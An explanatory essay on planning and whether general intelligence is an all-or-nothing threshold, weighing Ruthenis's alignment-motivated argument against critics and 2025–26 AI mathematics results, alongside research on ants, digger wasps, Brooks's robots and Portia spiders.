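# Is general intelligence a sharp threshold? Planning ability in animals, people and machines

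## What planning is, and what a threshold in it would mean

Planning is choosing an action by using a model of the world to compare the outcomes of several possible courses of action. Psychologists study it in people and rats, biologists look for it in crows and apes, and computer scientists have written programs that do it since the early years of artificial intelligence (AI). Their definitions differ mostly in wording. For example, *Looking deeper into the algorithms underlying human planning* (Kuperwajs, Russek and colleagues, 2026) defines planning as mentally simulating the consequences of possible courses of action and selecting the one with the highest expected value.

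Planning is closely tied to general intelligence, the ability to solve problems in unfamiliar domains as well as familiar ones. In *Planning with Brain-inspired AI*, Arakawa (2020) attributes this tie to a planner's ability to solve a problem on the spot, without new learning. People have disagreed for more than a century about whether general intelligence comes in degrees, so that a rat has a little and a person a lot, or whether a creature either has it or does not. Some doubt that it is a single ability.

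### Habit, signs and a closed road

A woman driving home from work usually turns left at the church and right at the petrol station without thinking. In a strange town she can do nearly as well by following the signs for her destination. Then one evening roadworks have closed the bridge, there are no diversion signs, and she pulls over to work out another route. *A recurrent network model of planning explains hippocampal replay and human behavior* uses nearly the same example and points out that, oddly, stopping to think brings no new information and only gets more out of the information she already has.

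All of this is goal-directed behaviour, meaning behaviour that reliably brings about an outcome and adjusts when circumstances change, whatever mechanism produces it. The habit adjusts least. She brakes for cyclists and waits at red lights, but habit can't get her around the dug-up bridge. Following signs lets her adjust to more changes because the highways department has done the planning for her, but it only works where there are signs.

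The habit and the sign-following are both policies. A policy is a mapping from situations to actions that an agent can apply without looking ahead, such as "at the church, turn left" or "at a junction, take the road shown on the sign". At the bridge she also needs a world model and search. A world model is an internal representation that predicts what will follow from an action ("the ring road comes out by the hospital"). Search is the explicit examination of possible sequences of future actions before choosing one.

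Neuroscientists often use "goal-directed" more strictly. *Goals and Habits in the Brain* (Dolan and Dayan, 2013), a review of research on rodents and people, calls behaviour goal-directed only if it reflects knowledge of what the action leads to and the agent wants that outcome at the moment of choice. It treats habits as the opposite of goal-directed actions. The wider sense is more useful for comparing insects with people and software because it doesn't require a particular mechanism.

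### Choosing by stored value and choosing by looking ahead

The driver's habit came from associative learning, in which stimuli and actions gain value from what has followed them, without any representation of the future. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* distinguishes associative learning from responses that evolution has built in. Dogs inherit the response of salivating at food, but they can learn to salivate at a bell that has come before food, or to press a lever because pressing it has brought food.

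The computer science version of this is called model-free reinforcement learning. The agent stores a numerical estimate of how well things will go from each situation or after each action, and picks the action with the best estimate. Suppose the driver has learned to expect 20 minutes from the left turn and 30 from the right, and after each drive she moves her estimate for the turn she took a fifth of the way towards the actual time. The bridge closes, and the left turn now takes 50 minutes. After one bad evening her estimate for left is 26, which is still less than 30, so she turns left again. After the second it is 30.8, so on the third evening she turns right.

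The usual learning rule does not even wait for her to get home. It updates the value V of the present situation s from the value of the next one, s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [ r + γV(s′) − V(s) ]

Here r is the reward received on the way, α sets how fast the agent learns, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. The term in square brackets is the prediction error, the gap between what the agent expected and what it now has reason to expect. Over many evenings, value spreads backwards along the route, from the front door to the last junction and eventually to the church. An agent can learn a long, well-ordered sequence of actions this way without ever considering anything beyond its next move.

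Model-based choice uses the world model instead. A driver who hears about the bridge on the radio and has a map in her head turns right on the first evening. Dolan and Dayan describe the trade-off as one between computation and memory. Stored values are quick to use, but they summarise the past and go out of date when the world changes or the agent stops wanting what it used to want. Experimenters test for this weakness with outcome devaluation, checking whether an animal keeps working for a food it no longer likes. Model-based choice can take such changes into account at once and works in places the agent has never been, but it requires time and working memory.

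People both plan and rely on stored values. The standard experiment is the two-step task, in which a participant first chooses between two options. Each option usually leads to its own second screen but occasionally to the other option's screen, where another choice may earn money. Suppose the first choice leads to the less likely screen and the participant is rewarded there. A model-free chooser repeats the first choice because a reward followed it, whereas a model-based chooser switches because the other option is more likely to lead back to that screen. Dolan and Dayan report that a mixture of the two methods best explains participants' choices, and that people rely more on stored values when they have to do a second demanding task at the same time. The two methods are harder to tell apart than this suggests, though. Kuperwajs and colleagues cite work arguing that clever model-free learning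 can produce the apparently model-based pattern, and other work arguing that planning on wrong assumptions about the task can produce the apparently model-free one.

### What search costs

If an agent has b options at each step and looks d steps ahead (its planning depth), a full search examines up to b^d sequences. A driver with three roads to choose from at each of ten junctions has 3^10, or 59,049, possible routes. Checking one per second would take her more than sixteen hours. With twenty junctions, there are about 3.5 billion routes, and checking them all would take about 110 years.

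Nobody plans by examining everything, and planners differ most interestingly in how they avoid it. One way is pruning, or dropping a branch as soon as it looks bad. *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012) gives a small case in which three two-way choices make eight sequences, and ignoring everything beyond one large loss removes nearly half the work. Pruning can miss something good that lies beyond the loss. Another way is to look a few steps ahead and then rely on stored values for the rest, which Kuperwajs and colleagues call "plan-until-habit". The driver works out how to reach a road she knows, then drives home from there by habit.

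Subgoals reduce the search the most. If she first plans a route to the hospital, five junctions away, and then a route home from there, another five, she has 243 routes to consider for each half, or 486 in all, instead of 59,049. This helps only if the hospital is a sensible place to go through. Long-range strategic planning means planning with subgoals, over many steps or a long time, for needs or situations that are not present now. It depends on choosing those subgoals well.

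Ordinary success may not require much planning. In *A Theory of Intelligences*, Hochberg (2024) divides intelligence into "solving", which deals with the uncertainty immediately at hand, and "planning", by which he means breaking a complex goal into a sequence of subgoals. He argues that good solving can be enough to reach some goals, while finding the most promising path is never enough without the ability to follow it. His framework is theoretical and does not establish how many real goals can be reached by solving alone.

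### Distant ends without foresight

Planning depth is different from how long an action takes to pay off. A young bird flying south in its first autumn has never lived through a winter, and neither has a young squirrel burying nuts in its first autumn. Both behaviours pay off months later, but they can exist without any animal representing the coming cold, because ancestors that behaved this way left more offspring. Natural selection has the same role here as the highways department had in the driver's case. Conversely, a chess player with a minute on the clock may look six moves ahead and finish carrying out the plan before the minute is up.

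A delayed benefit is therefore not proof of planning, and neither is a high score on a long task. This matters for AI, where researchers describe an agent's abilities by its time horizon. This is the length of the tasks it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon measures what the agent gets done, and a program could reach the same one by deep search or by a very good policy.

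Even perfect play may not reveal how a player chooses its moves. *Intuitions about goal-directed behavior*, an essay on AI risk, compares two players of noughts and crosses that make identical moves. One finds the best move from the rules by searching through possible continuations, while the other looks it up in a giant table. If the rules are reversed so that three in a row loses, the searcher still plays perfectly, but the table loses to any competent opponent. This is why so many experiments on planning, in animals and machines, put the subject in a situation it has not met before. However, a policy that has learned from enough varied situations may handle the new one without planning.

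### Three meanings of "threshold"

The claim that planning or general intelligence has a threshold can mean at least three things, and people often treat an argument for one as support for another.

A threshold in mechanism is a component or algorithm that a system either has or lacks. A threshold in results is a point at which a small difference in ability produces a large difference in results. A gap in the distribution is a range of planning ability that no known species or system falls within.

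The driver's town can have any one of these thresholds without the others. Suppose first that some residents drive purely by habit, while the rest have mental maps and look between one and ten junctions ahead. Each resident either has a map or doesn't, so there is a threshold in mechanism. But in a month without roadworks everyone gets home in 20 minutes, so performance doesn't jump. There is also no gap in planning depth, because some residents plan at every depth from zero to ten junctions.

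Suppose every driver has a map and the bridge is closed. The only quick detour starts with a turn that looks like a mistake unless the driver looks six junctions ahead. Drivers who look five ahead reject it and sit in traffic for an hour, while those who look six ahead get home in 25 minutes. This is a threshold in results, even though all the drivers use the same method and there is no gap in how far ahead they look.

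Suppose the bridge reopens and everyone who looks four to seven junctions ahead moves away. Their departure leaves a gap in the town's distribution of planning depth. The remaining drivers still share one method, and if each extra junction of foresight saves them a steady half minute, their results don't jump at any depth. Extinction can leave the same kind of gap between species, and there are no living Neanderthals or *Homo erectus* to compare with people today.

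The threshold in results came from the closed bridge as much as from the drivers. With a different detour, it could have been at three junctions or at nine, or there could have been no threshold at all. Anyone who claims such a threshold for intelligence in general has to say which tasks produce it, and why it would be in the same place for so many tasks.

A threshold in mechanism is harder to pin down than the map example suggests, because there are intermediate mechanisms such as the successor representation. For each place, the agent stores how often it can expect to visit every other place later, and it multiplies these figures by what each place is worth to it now. If the driver's sister moves across town, the agent can head for the new address at once, provided it already knows the area, but if the bridge closes, its stored figures are still based on routes over the bridge. Kuperwajs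 and colleagues treat this method and one-step-at-a-time simulation as two ends of a continuum, with coarser and finer kinds of look-ahead between them.

The line is also hard to draw in artificial systems. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) examines a neural network trained to play Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The network has no explicit world model or search procedure built in. The researchers asked whether it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. Simple classifiers could decode from the network's internal activity, square by square, which way it planned to push each box. The researchers saw the plan change from a short route that was blocked to a longer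 one. When they altered the internal plan, the network's moves changed to match.

The evidence for the evaluating step is mostly worked examples, all from one network and one game. The intervention is stronger evidence, enough to show that "model-free" describes how engineers built a system and may not accurately describe what the system has learned to compute. A threshold in mechanism could still exist, but finding it would mean examining the computation, because the parts the designers put in don't settle the matter.

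### Degree or kind

In *Comparison of the Mental Powers of Man and the Lower Animals*, a chapter of *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin wrote that the mental difference between humans and the higher animals is "certainly one of degree and not of kind". He supported this with intermediate cases, arguing that a higher level of mental power could have developed from a lower one where fine gradations connect the two.

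The opposite view is that human general intelligence differs in kind from anything in other animals. Thane Ruthenis, a writer on AI alignment, holds this view in its strongest form, calling general intelligence all or nothing. Hochberg's view is between the two. He proposes a series of transitions, from dealing with local uncertainty, through linking steps in sequence and then combining them, to general intelligence in humans.

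Darwin granted in the same sentence that the difference is great, so his claim allows for a wide gap between people and every living ape. It also allows for a point past which slightly better planning brings farming and cities. The claim would be false if every healthy human had a mental component of which no other animal had even a rudiment.

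## The argument that general intelligence is all or nothing

Ruthenis made his case in a 2023 essay on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people want. The essay, *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, tries to explain why a few researchers expect AI to change abruptly and dangerously at some point, while most people at the big AI companies do not. Ruthenis traces his own pessimism to the single belief that general intelligence is all or nothing. He names Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and John Wentworth as fellow pessimists, but speaks only for himself and notes that they disagree with some of his framing.

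### From Turing machines to a universal planner

His main analogy is with Turing-completeness. A system is Turing-complete if, given enough time and memory, it can carry out any computation that any computer can. The name comes from Alan Turing, who in 1936 described a simple imaginary machine that could imitate any other machine of its type, given a description of it. A vending machine is not Turing-complete. It has a fixed number of internal states, so it can add up coins to some limit, but it can't check whether the brackets match in a formula of any length. A laptop with enough memory can do that, and it can also imitate the vending machine.

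Ruthenis concludes from this that an important ability can be all or nothing. He also points to probability theory, where a few simple requirements for consistent reasoning determine the rules that anything reasoning correctly from limited information must follow. He offers both as analogies. They make it more plausible that one principle lies behind general intelligence, but they don't show that one does.

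Ruthenis starts from the claim that humans can model any system that mathematics can describe, and that they do it by abstraction. They treat a long series of chess moves as a strategy, and a crowd of traders as a market. Each abstraction follows its own rules (a ball behaves nothing like the particles in it), yet people can learn the rules at every level. Some systems are too big to hold in the head, but he treats this as a limit of quantity that pen and paper can ease. If mathematics can describe everything in the world, then people can in principle understand all of it.

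He thinks any capable agent would need the same ability. The world is far too large for an agent living in it to represent in full, so the agent has to work with summaries, and knowing chemistry would do little to prepare it for geopolitics. An agent that could handle only certain kinds of summary would eventually face a situation it couldn't understand.

In the discussion under the essay, Ruthenis added a planning algorithm, because a model of the world does nothing until something uses it. The algorithm can use any model the mind builds to choose actions, and it is what he means by general intelligence. Suppose a woman who has forgotten noughts and crosses is told the rules and has an hour to think before she plays a machine that moves at random. Ruthenis expects her to win easily, and he doubts that she would prepare mainly by playing imaginary games. She would study the rules, see that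 the centre square is a good one to take, and only then try out moves in her head. On his account, a person can plan with a concept she has only heard described, whereas an animal can't plan with a concept until experience has attached a value to it. For example, an animal that meets a new fruit has to taste it to find out whether it is good.

He concludes that general intelligence is all or nothing because it requires Turing-completeness, which is all or nothing. This step looks weak. Running requires being alive, which is all or nothing, but running speed comes in degrees. Similarly, a planner might be able to use most kinds of model but not all, or use every kind but only to a limited extent. The conclusion follows only if the ability to use arbitrary models is indivisible, and the essay gives examples of that ability without proving this.

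### Why the change might not show at first

Ruthenis does not expect a new general component to take over at once. It might have little computing power or run only occasionally, instinct might override it most of the time, and the rest of the mind might not yet have learned to use it well. He points out that *Homo sapiens* spent thousands of years hunting and gathering after reaching its modern brain size. So he predicts a threshold in mechanism, followed later by a threshold in results.

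He suggested that the delay could be very short in a language model, a program that learns from huge amounts of text to predict what comes next. These models already have a great deal of computing power, and their instincts, as he calls them, are far more advanced than any animal's. If a general component formed inside one, it might go from feeble to superhuman within a few steps of a single training run.

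He admits that this caveat makes the claim hard to test. In his example, a language model is given "vulpnftj = -1" and correctly works out 3 + vulpnftj, although the word had almost certainly never appeared as a variable in its training data. He imagines that the model has a ready-made module for variables and slots the new name into it. A module for solving equations sits above that one, and a module for mathematical reasoning in general sits above both. With enough modules, a model could answer nearly any question without building a new one. He put the chance that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, was general even in a weak form at under 2%.

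Testing the model on a newly invented game wouldn't settle the matter, because the game might closely resemble others in the training data. If the model invented a new science, that would settle it, but he thought only a superintelligent system could do that, and by then it would be too late to run tests. He later proposed an intermediate test, in which researchers would train a model on what people knew up to some date, pick an obscure branch of mathematics, and guide the model through everything mathematicians had discovered in it since. Each step would be small, but the model couldn't get through them all without reusing ideas it had built along the way.

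### Universal explainers and specialised brains

The physicist David Deutsch made a related argument earlier, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). He describes a "jump to universality", in which a system improved bit by bit suddenly becomes able to do everything in some domain. For example, ten digits and a rule about position are enough to write any whole number, while Roman numerals need new symbols as the numbers grow. Deutsch holds that humans made such a jump in explanation and can understand anything that can be understood. He argues that memory and speed don't limit them in principle, because computers can supply more of both. He differs from Ruthenis on how a machine would make the jump. Ordinary computers are already universal, so he thinks they lack only the right program, and that making them better at particular tasks brings nobody closer to writing it. His example also shows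 that a system can be very useful without being universal, since the Romans ran an empire with their numerals.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued in public about whether even humans have general intelligence. LeCun, who was about to leave Meta, said on a podcast that there is no such thing and that people only seem general to themselves. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his example that people are terrible at chess compared with machines, because they lack the memory and speed to explore the tree of possible moves. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He granted that any finite system has to specialise to some degree, but argued that the brain's architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data, which makes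 it an approximate Turing machine. He added that people had invented chess with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

LeCun and Hassabis disagree less than they seem to. LeCun is describing what people do well with the memory they have, while Hassabis is describing what they could learn with unlimited memory. But Hassabis also counted today's large AI models as approximate Turing machines, and a month later, at Davos, he called current systems "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence (Fortune, 2026). This is a bigger problem for the all-or-nothing view than his disagreement with LeCun, because if he is right both times, those systems must be missing something other than Turing's kind of generality.

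The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, pointed out that a universal machine can run any other machine's program but usually runs it much more slowly. If intelligence includes responding in time, a universal machine could be much less intelligent than the machine it imitates.

### Replies to Ruthenis

The commenter cfoster0, the most persistent critic under Ruthenis's essay, argued that the Turing analogy counts against him. The threshold for Turing-completeness is extremely low. Rule 110 passes it, and is just a row of black and white cells. Each cell changes colour according to its own colour and those of its two neighbours, and the complete rule fits in a table of eight entries. Turing-completeness is also the last threshold of its type, since a supercomputer can't compute anything that Rule 110 couldn't compute eventually.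 If minds are like this, many animals may be past the threshold, and so may the neural networks of 1995. The differences people care about would then come from memory, algorithms and accumulated knowledge, all of which can improve gradually.

Ruthenis answered that if such a simple, general problem-solver worked at the scale of a 1995 network, people would have found it by hand long ago and would be using it for everything from sorting lists to recognising images. He thinks the general algorithm only becomes useful on top of a rich world model and many rules of thumb. cfoster0 replied that a low threshold doesn't make good programs easy to find. Fully general planners already exist in theory. One of them, AIXI, plans with every computable model of its surroundings, but cfoster0 knew of no approximation to it that had brought gains to match its generality.

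cfoster0 also appealed to the history of AI. People once thought that logic, mathematics, strategy games, language and art each needed some core of general intelligence. Engineers then built programs that did one of these without the others. After decades of this, cfoster0 saw little reason to expect the next ability to be different. Ruthenis's picture of stacked modules can explain such programs, but it does so by granting that a system can go a very long way without the general component.

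cfoster0 asked Ruthenis what the world would look like if there were no threshold. Ruthenis said he would expect animals' minds to be more varied, people to cope worse with unfamiliar problems, and the universe to be harder to understand. Octopuses, for instance, might regularly do things that benefited them for reasons no human could work out. He said that in reality people can always work out why an animal does what it does, and that this suggests human thought covers everything animal thought does.

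The prediction is fair, but it is a weak test. cfoster0 pointed out that people once found animals and the rest of nature as baffling as any other species did, and came to understand them through generations of shared work. Another commenter asked how anyone would know if some things were beyond human understanding, since people don't know what they don't know. Biologists have not explained everything octopuses do, and it is hard to tell whether people can't solve the remaining puzzles or just haven't solved them yet.

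cfoster0 thought language and culture could account for the human lead without any extra component. Ruthenis replied that no species could have language and culture without the component, so for him the two explanations were the same. He suggested that they would get no further without mathematical frameworks and experiments.

One reader agreed with Ruthenis that universality is all or nothing, but expected a system to reach it by steadily learning more rules, with no sudden jump in ability. Ruthenis objected that a system past that point can build new concepts out of its earlier ones, so each advance helps it make the next. The reader answered that AI research already has a feedback loop like this, because AI helps researchers build better AI, and that nobody had shown the new loop would be much stronger.

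Another reader, who found it odd to give GPT-4 a zero for general intelligence, proposed a different analogy, the sum of a geometric series:

1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1 / (1 − r)

When r is 0.5, the sum is 2. At 0.8 it is 5, at 0.9 it is 10, and as r approaches 1 it grows without limit. Equal increases in r add more and more to the sum, though the rule for getting from one term to the next never changes. An intelligence that worked this way would show a sharp threshold in its results even though its mechanism had none.

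Another objection is that a Turing-complete system strictly needs unlimited memory, which no brain or computer has. One commenter could see a sharp line between Turing-complete minds and lesser ones only when he imagined infinite memory. When he considered real minds, he alternated between doubting that humans are general and believing that most animals and language models are. Ruthenis answers that memory is only a matter of quantity. This defends the claim that humans are general despite their limited memory, but a critic can use the same reasoning to argue that crows are general too.

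### Judging by behaviour

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, use a common definition of general intelligence, the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do, and argue that any exact threshold for it is arbitrary. People can still recognise that humans have general intelligence and that a pocket calculator doesn't, however good it is at arithmetic. Between these clear cases, evidence for general intelligence accumulates. Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, summarises the paper's three levels of evidence as ordinary conversation, expert performance in several fields, and revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen, Belkin and colleagues hold that the best language models had reached the first two levels by early 2026, and that few humans reach the third.

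The philosopher Tim Maudlin objected on Daily Nous that behaviour can't settle the matter, because a large enough look-up table, like the one for noughts and crosses, could give all the right answers without any intelligence. Chen and colleagues reply to the sceptic that people judge one another by behaviour too. That is a reasonable way to decide whom or what to call intelligent, but it doesn't refute Ruthenis's main claim, because performance can rise gradually even if the change inside is sudden, as his own caveat allows.

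### What the mathematics of 2026 does to the argument

Ruthenis had also tied the threshold to original research, and this part of his view has since been tested. In 2023 he wrote that an AI research assistant would either be general, and so a threat to human existence, or contribute nothing new. He argued that inventing a field of mathematics means handling objects unlike any before, so a program that could do it would have all the basic machinery of general intelligence. In March 2025, in *A Bear Case*, he still expected that no known approach would lead to general intelligence and that language models would not solve mathematics. He thought reports of AI making discoveries on its own would turn out to be misleading or cherry-picked. But he added that if language models did solve mathematics, his other predictions might also be wrong.

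That July an AI system reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. The mathematician Daniel Litt, quoted by Simon Willison (2025), thought it obvious that a machine proof of the Riemann hypothesis was not clearly on the horizon. He noted that contestants spend about an hour and a half on each problem, while good research takes months or years. *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that in February 2026 AI models solved more than half of the ten research-level questions in a challenge called First Proof. A few weeks later the computer scientist Donald Knuth learned that Anthropic's model Claude had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. In a note that Willison (2026) reproduces, he called it an advance in "creative problem solving". In May an OpenAI model disproved geometry's 80-year-old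 unit distance conjecture, and by August the company had published solutions to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade.

Then on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis is an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. He wrote the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day the organisations behind Lean and its main library of proofs declared "full confidence" that the proof is correct (quoted in Singal, 2026, *The Strange, Dark Tale*).

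One could defend the 2023 view by saying that Alpöge supplied the general intelligence, but his own account suggests that Claude also contributed something new. The mathematician Steven Strogatz called the pair a skilled "AI jockey" on a very fast "AI horse", a remark quoted in The Algorithmic Bridge's *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*. Alpöge's account, which Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, gives Claude more credit than that. Alpöge chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and found the right place to try them. After that, he says, Claude far outpaced him. An older argument that proves a similar result for functions relies on a property called multiplicity, which is hard to find in the whole numbers. The two of them looked for a substitute in a chain of constructions called theta lifts, and Claude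 suggested how long the chain should be, one of dozens of steps that left Alpöge in awe.

That leaves two possibilities. Perhaps such systems are general, in which case general intelligence arrived without a visible jump. Progress looks gradual, though very fast. Quanta Magazine compares the Olympiad results to starting an ambitious university course in mathematics and First Proof to finishing graduate school. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who had once wondered whether Olympiad gold would amount to general intelligence, agrees in his interview with Grant Sanderson that the milestone passed without a moment when general intelligence arrived. The Riemann proof did surprise people. Yudkowsky noted that a week earlier forecasters still expected one in 2035. But a single famous problem is a poor test for a jump in ability, because even if ability rises steadily, the problem goes from unsolved to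 solved all at once when ability passes some level.

Ruthenis's caveat allows that the general component could arrive unnoticed. But he also expected abilities to rise sharply once it took control, and a system that helps to prove the Riemann hypothesis is hardly in the weak early stage he described. He could still say that the component is new and the jump is coming. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, expects something like that. In Hindustan Times' *Meta's AI chief talks about superintelligence*, he takes the proof as a sign that models will soon automate their own improvement.

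The other possibility is that much original work needs no general component. In August 2026 the security researcher Bruce Schneier wrote in *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* that AI's mathematical results were either counterexamples or new applications of known techniques. Ruthenis had allowed for such results in 2023. He argued that a language model has all of human knowledge in view at once, so it can connect two distant ideas even if no one person knows both, and he didn't count that as truly new research. The Riemann proof partly fits his description, since it combines ideas from several parts of number theory. Yet the mathematician Terence Tao had said in March 2026 that people prize the problem because solving it would take either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between unconnected areas. If making such connections is only interpolation, then interpolation can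 produce mathematics at the highest human level. It might still not be enough for much else. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* raises the possibility of models that solve the hardest problems in mathematics but struggle to plan a wedding.

The second possibility seems to me the more likely for now, because it asks for no hidden event that left so little trace.

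Neither possibility rules out a threshold in mechanism. But to keep his threshold, Ruthenis must either give up the claim that crossing it causes a visible jump or accept that systems below it can do original research.

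## Insects, spiders and robots that plan little or not at all

Most animals manage without anything like Ruthenis's universal planner, and some reach distant goals without planning at all.

### How a desert ant finds its way home

*Cataglyphis* ants live in deserts with few landmarks, where the heat destroys scent trails. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* describes how the ants wander in all directions on foraging trips of up to 1,200 metres, then walk straight back to the nest.

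The ant does this by path integration, which means keeping a running estimate of the direction and distance to the nest. It judges the direction of each stretch it walks mainly from the sun and the pattern of polarised light in the sky, and the length mainly from its strides. It then updates the estimate and can forget the stretch.

Suppose an ant walks 30 metres east and then 40 metres north. The nest is now 50 metres away, roughly to the south-west. If the ant then walks 30 metres west, the nest is 40 metres due south. The ant has walked 100 metres, but it only has to remember one direction and one distance. If stretch i has length dᵢ and direction θᵢ, measured anticlockwise from east, the vector that leads home is

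H = −Σ dᵢ (cos θᵢ, sin θᵢ)

An ant's brain probably doesn't use coordinates like these, but it must do something that gives much the same answer.

Biologists long argued about how ants measure distance. *Walking on inclines* explains that energy use can't be the measure, because ants carrying food home still judge the distance correctly. Wittlinger, Wehner and Wolf (2006), in *The Ant Odometer*, tested whether ants use their steps. They let ants walk 10 metres from the nest to a feeder, then glued stilts to the legs of some and cut off the lower legs of others before the walk back. The ants on stilts walked about 15 metres before they started searching for the nest, while those on stumps walked only about 6. Both groups took roughly the right number of strides, but their strides were now longer or shorter than on the way out. Carey, in *When Ants Go Marching, They Count Their Steps*, adds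 that the ants became more accurate once they were used to their new legs. By then they were measuring the outward trip in the same altered strides.

Path integration is goal-directed, since it gets the ant home from wherever it is. But the ant follows a policy of walking in the direction of the home vector until the remaining distance is zero, without comparing possible routes.

### The wasp that checks its burrow

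A digger wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to her burrow and leaves it at the entrance while she checks inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches during the check, she drags it back to the entrance and checks again. In the usual version of the story, a wasp did this forty times in a row and never pulled the cricket straight in. Douglas Hofstadter and Daniel Dennett made the story famous as an example of behaviour that looks intelligent but is mechanical, and Hofstadter coined the word "sphexish" for such behaviour, after the wasp genus *Sphex*.

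*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) traces the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who did report forty repeats in 1879. But Fabre also tested a second colony, where the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after a few attempts. A third colony behaved like the first. Later observers also got mixed results. In the largest test that Keijzer describes, Jane Brockmann (1985) moved the prey of 31 wasps up to fifteen times each. Twelve wasps repeated the check every time and ten broke out of the loop. Five gave up looking for their prey, and four didn't finish for other reasons.

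The check also has some use. Some wasps enter the burrow head first so that they can turn round inside and come out facing the prey, ready to grab it and back in. Brockmann thought repositioning the prey each time helped to stop it getting stuck in the entrance.

Keijzer shows that the wasps are less rigid than in the story, but he doesn't show that they plan. A rule that weakens with repetition would also get a wasp out of the loop. The most inventive wasp in his account had a burrow on a steep slope, and her caterpillar slid away six times. The seventh time, she gripped it by the middle, dragged it above the hole and braked it with her legs while she turned round. This may have been insight, but after six failures it may equally have been trial and error.

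### Brooks's robots

In the 1980s Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, set out to build robots that worked more like insects. Earlier robots such as Shakey, which researchers in California built around 1970, modelled the room, planned their actions and then carried them out. They were slow and needed specially prepared rooms.

Brooks connected sensors to motors through simple reactions, which he stacked in layers. The bottom layer of his first robot, Allen, steered it away from obstacles. The next layer made it wander, and a third made it head for distant places it could detect. If a person stepped in front of Allen as it crossed a room, the bottom layer turned it aside and the third layer then brought it back on course, although no part of the robot contained a plan for getting round people.

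Another robot, Herbert, collected empty drinks cans from offices. Once it stopped in front of a can, its arm reached out, and its hand closed when something broke a beam between the fingers. The hand needed no signal from the arm, so a person could put a can between Herbert's fingers and the robot would take it. A third robot, Genghis, walked over rough ground on six legs without a central controller.

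Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* (1991) that the world is its own best model, because a robot that can look again doesn't need to remember or predict. This works well as long as the robot can tell from its surroundings what to do next. The cognitive scientist David Kirsh replied the same year that many activities, such as taking precautions against something that hasn't happened yet, don't meet this condition. The robot Herbert could pick up a can it came across, but it couldn't work out which of two distant offices to visit first.

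Brooks's student Maja Matarić partly solved this problem with a robot called Toto. As Toto moved around, it recorded landmarks and linked each one to its neighbours. When someone chose a destination, a signal spread from that landmark through the links, and Toto used the signal to decide which way to go. Toto had no separate planning program, but it could use its map to reach places out of sight, so it is hard to say which side of a threshold in mechanism it belongs on.

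### Spiders that choose a route before setting off

*Portia* is a genus of jumping spiders that hunt other spiders, often in the prey's own web. A direct path to the prey may be dangerous or may not exist, so *Portia* often takes a long detour and loses sight of the prey on the way.

*Araneophagic jumping spiders discriminate between detour routes* (Tarsitano and Jackson, 1997) tested whether the spiders choose a route in advance. Each spider started on top of a cylinder 25 centimetres high. From there it could see two dishes, each at the end of its own raised walkway, and its prey, a dead spider hanging over one of the dishes. To reach either walkway it had to climb down, and from the ground it could no longer see the prey. In some arrangements it also had to walk directly away from the prey, or go past the start of the wrong walkway. The researchers used twelve arrangements and 624 spiders,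 all new to detours, and tested each spider once.

Most of the spiders that chose a walkway chose the right one, and the preference was statistically significant in five of the six pairs of arrangements. But many spiders chose neither walkway, and most of these wandered around the base and left. About a third of those on the right route gave up before they reached the dish. Spiders on the wrong route gave up more often, and nearly half of them did so at the top of the first pole, although spiders could not see the prey from there on either route. Tarsitano and Jackson could not explain how these spiders could tell that they were on the wrong route.

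Later experiments produced clearer results. In *The execution of planned detours by spider-eating predators*, Cross and Jackson (2016) surrounded the walkways with water, which these spiders avoid, and removed the prey once the spider had left the tower. They found a significant preference for the right route in all 15 species they tested. *Arthropod Intelligence?* (Cross, Carvell and colleagues, 2020) gives the totals as 251 right choices and 15 wrong ones, or 94% right.

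The spiders did less well when they had to decide whether a detour was necessary. In *Portia's capacity to decide whether a detour is necessary*, Cross and Jackson (2019) gave them a single indirect walkway and sometimes also a causeway straight to the prey.

| What the spider saw from the tower | Went straight ahead | Took the detour |
|---|---|---|
| Prey, with a causeway | 49 | 11 |
| Prey, no causeway | 22 | 38 |
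| Leaves, with a causeway | 15 | 0 |
| Leaves, no causeway | 4 | 0 |

These counts exclude the spiders that left by an exit wall. The spiders clearly took account of both the prey and the causeway, but when there was no causeway, more than a third still headed for the water's edge.

There are several simpler explanations than planning. Learning can't explain the results, because each spider had only one trial. D. E. Hill suggested in 1979 that jumping spiders just head for objects that bring them closer to the prey. That would explain many short detours, but not those that first lead away from the prey. In *Extended spider cognition* (2017), Japyassú and Laland argue that small animals save brain tissue by leaving some information processing to their surroundings, and that a spider's web is part of its cognitive system. The spiders in these experiments had no web to help them choose a walkway,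 though the walkways themselves may have helped.

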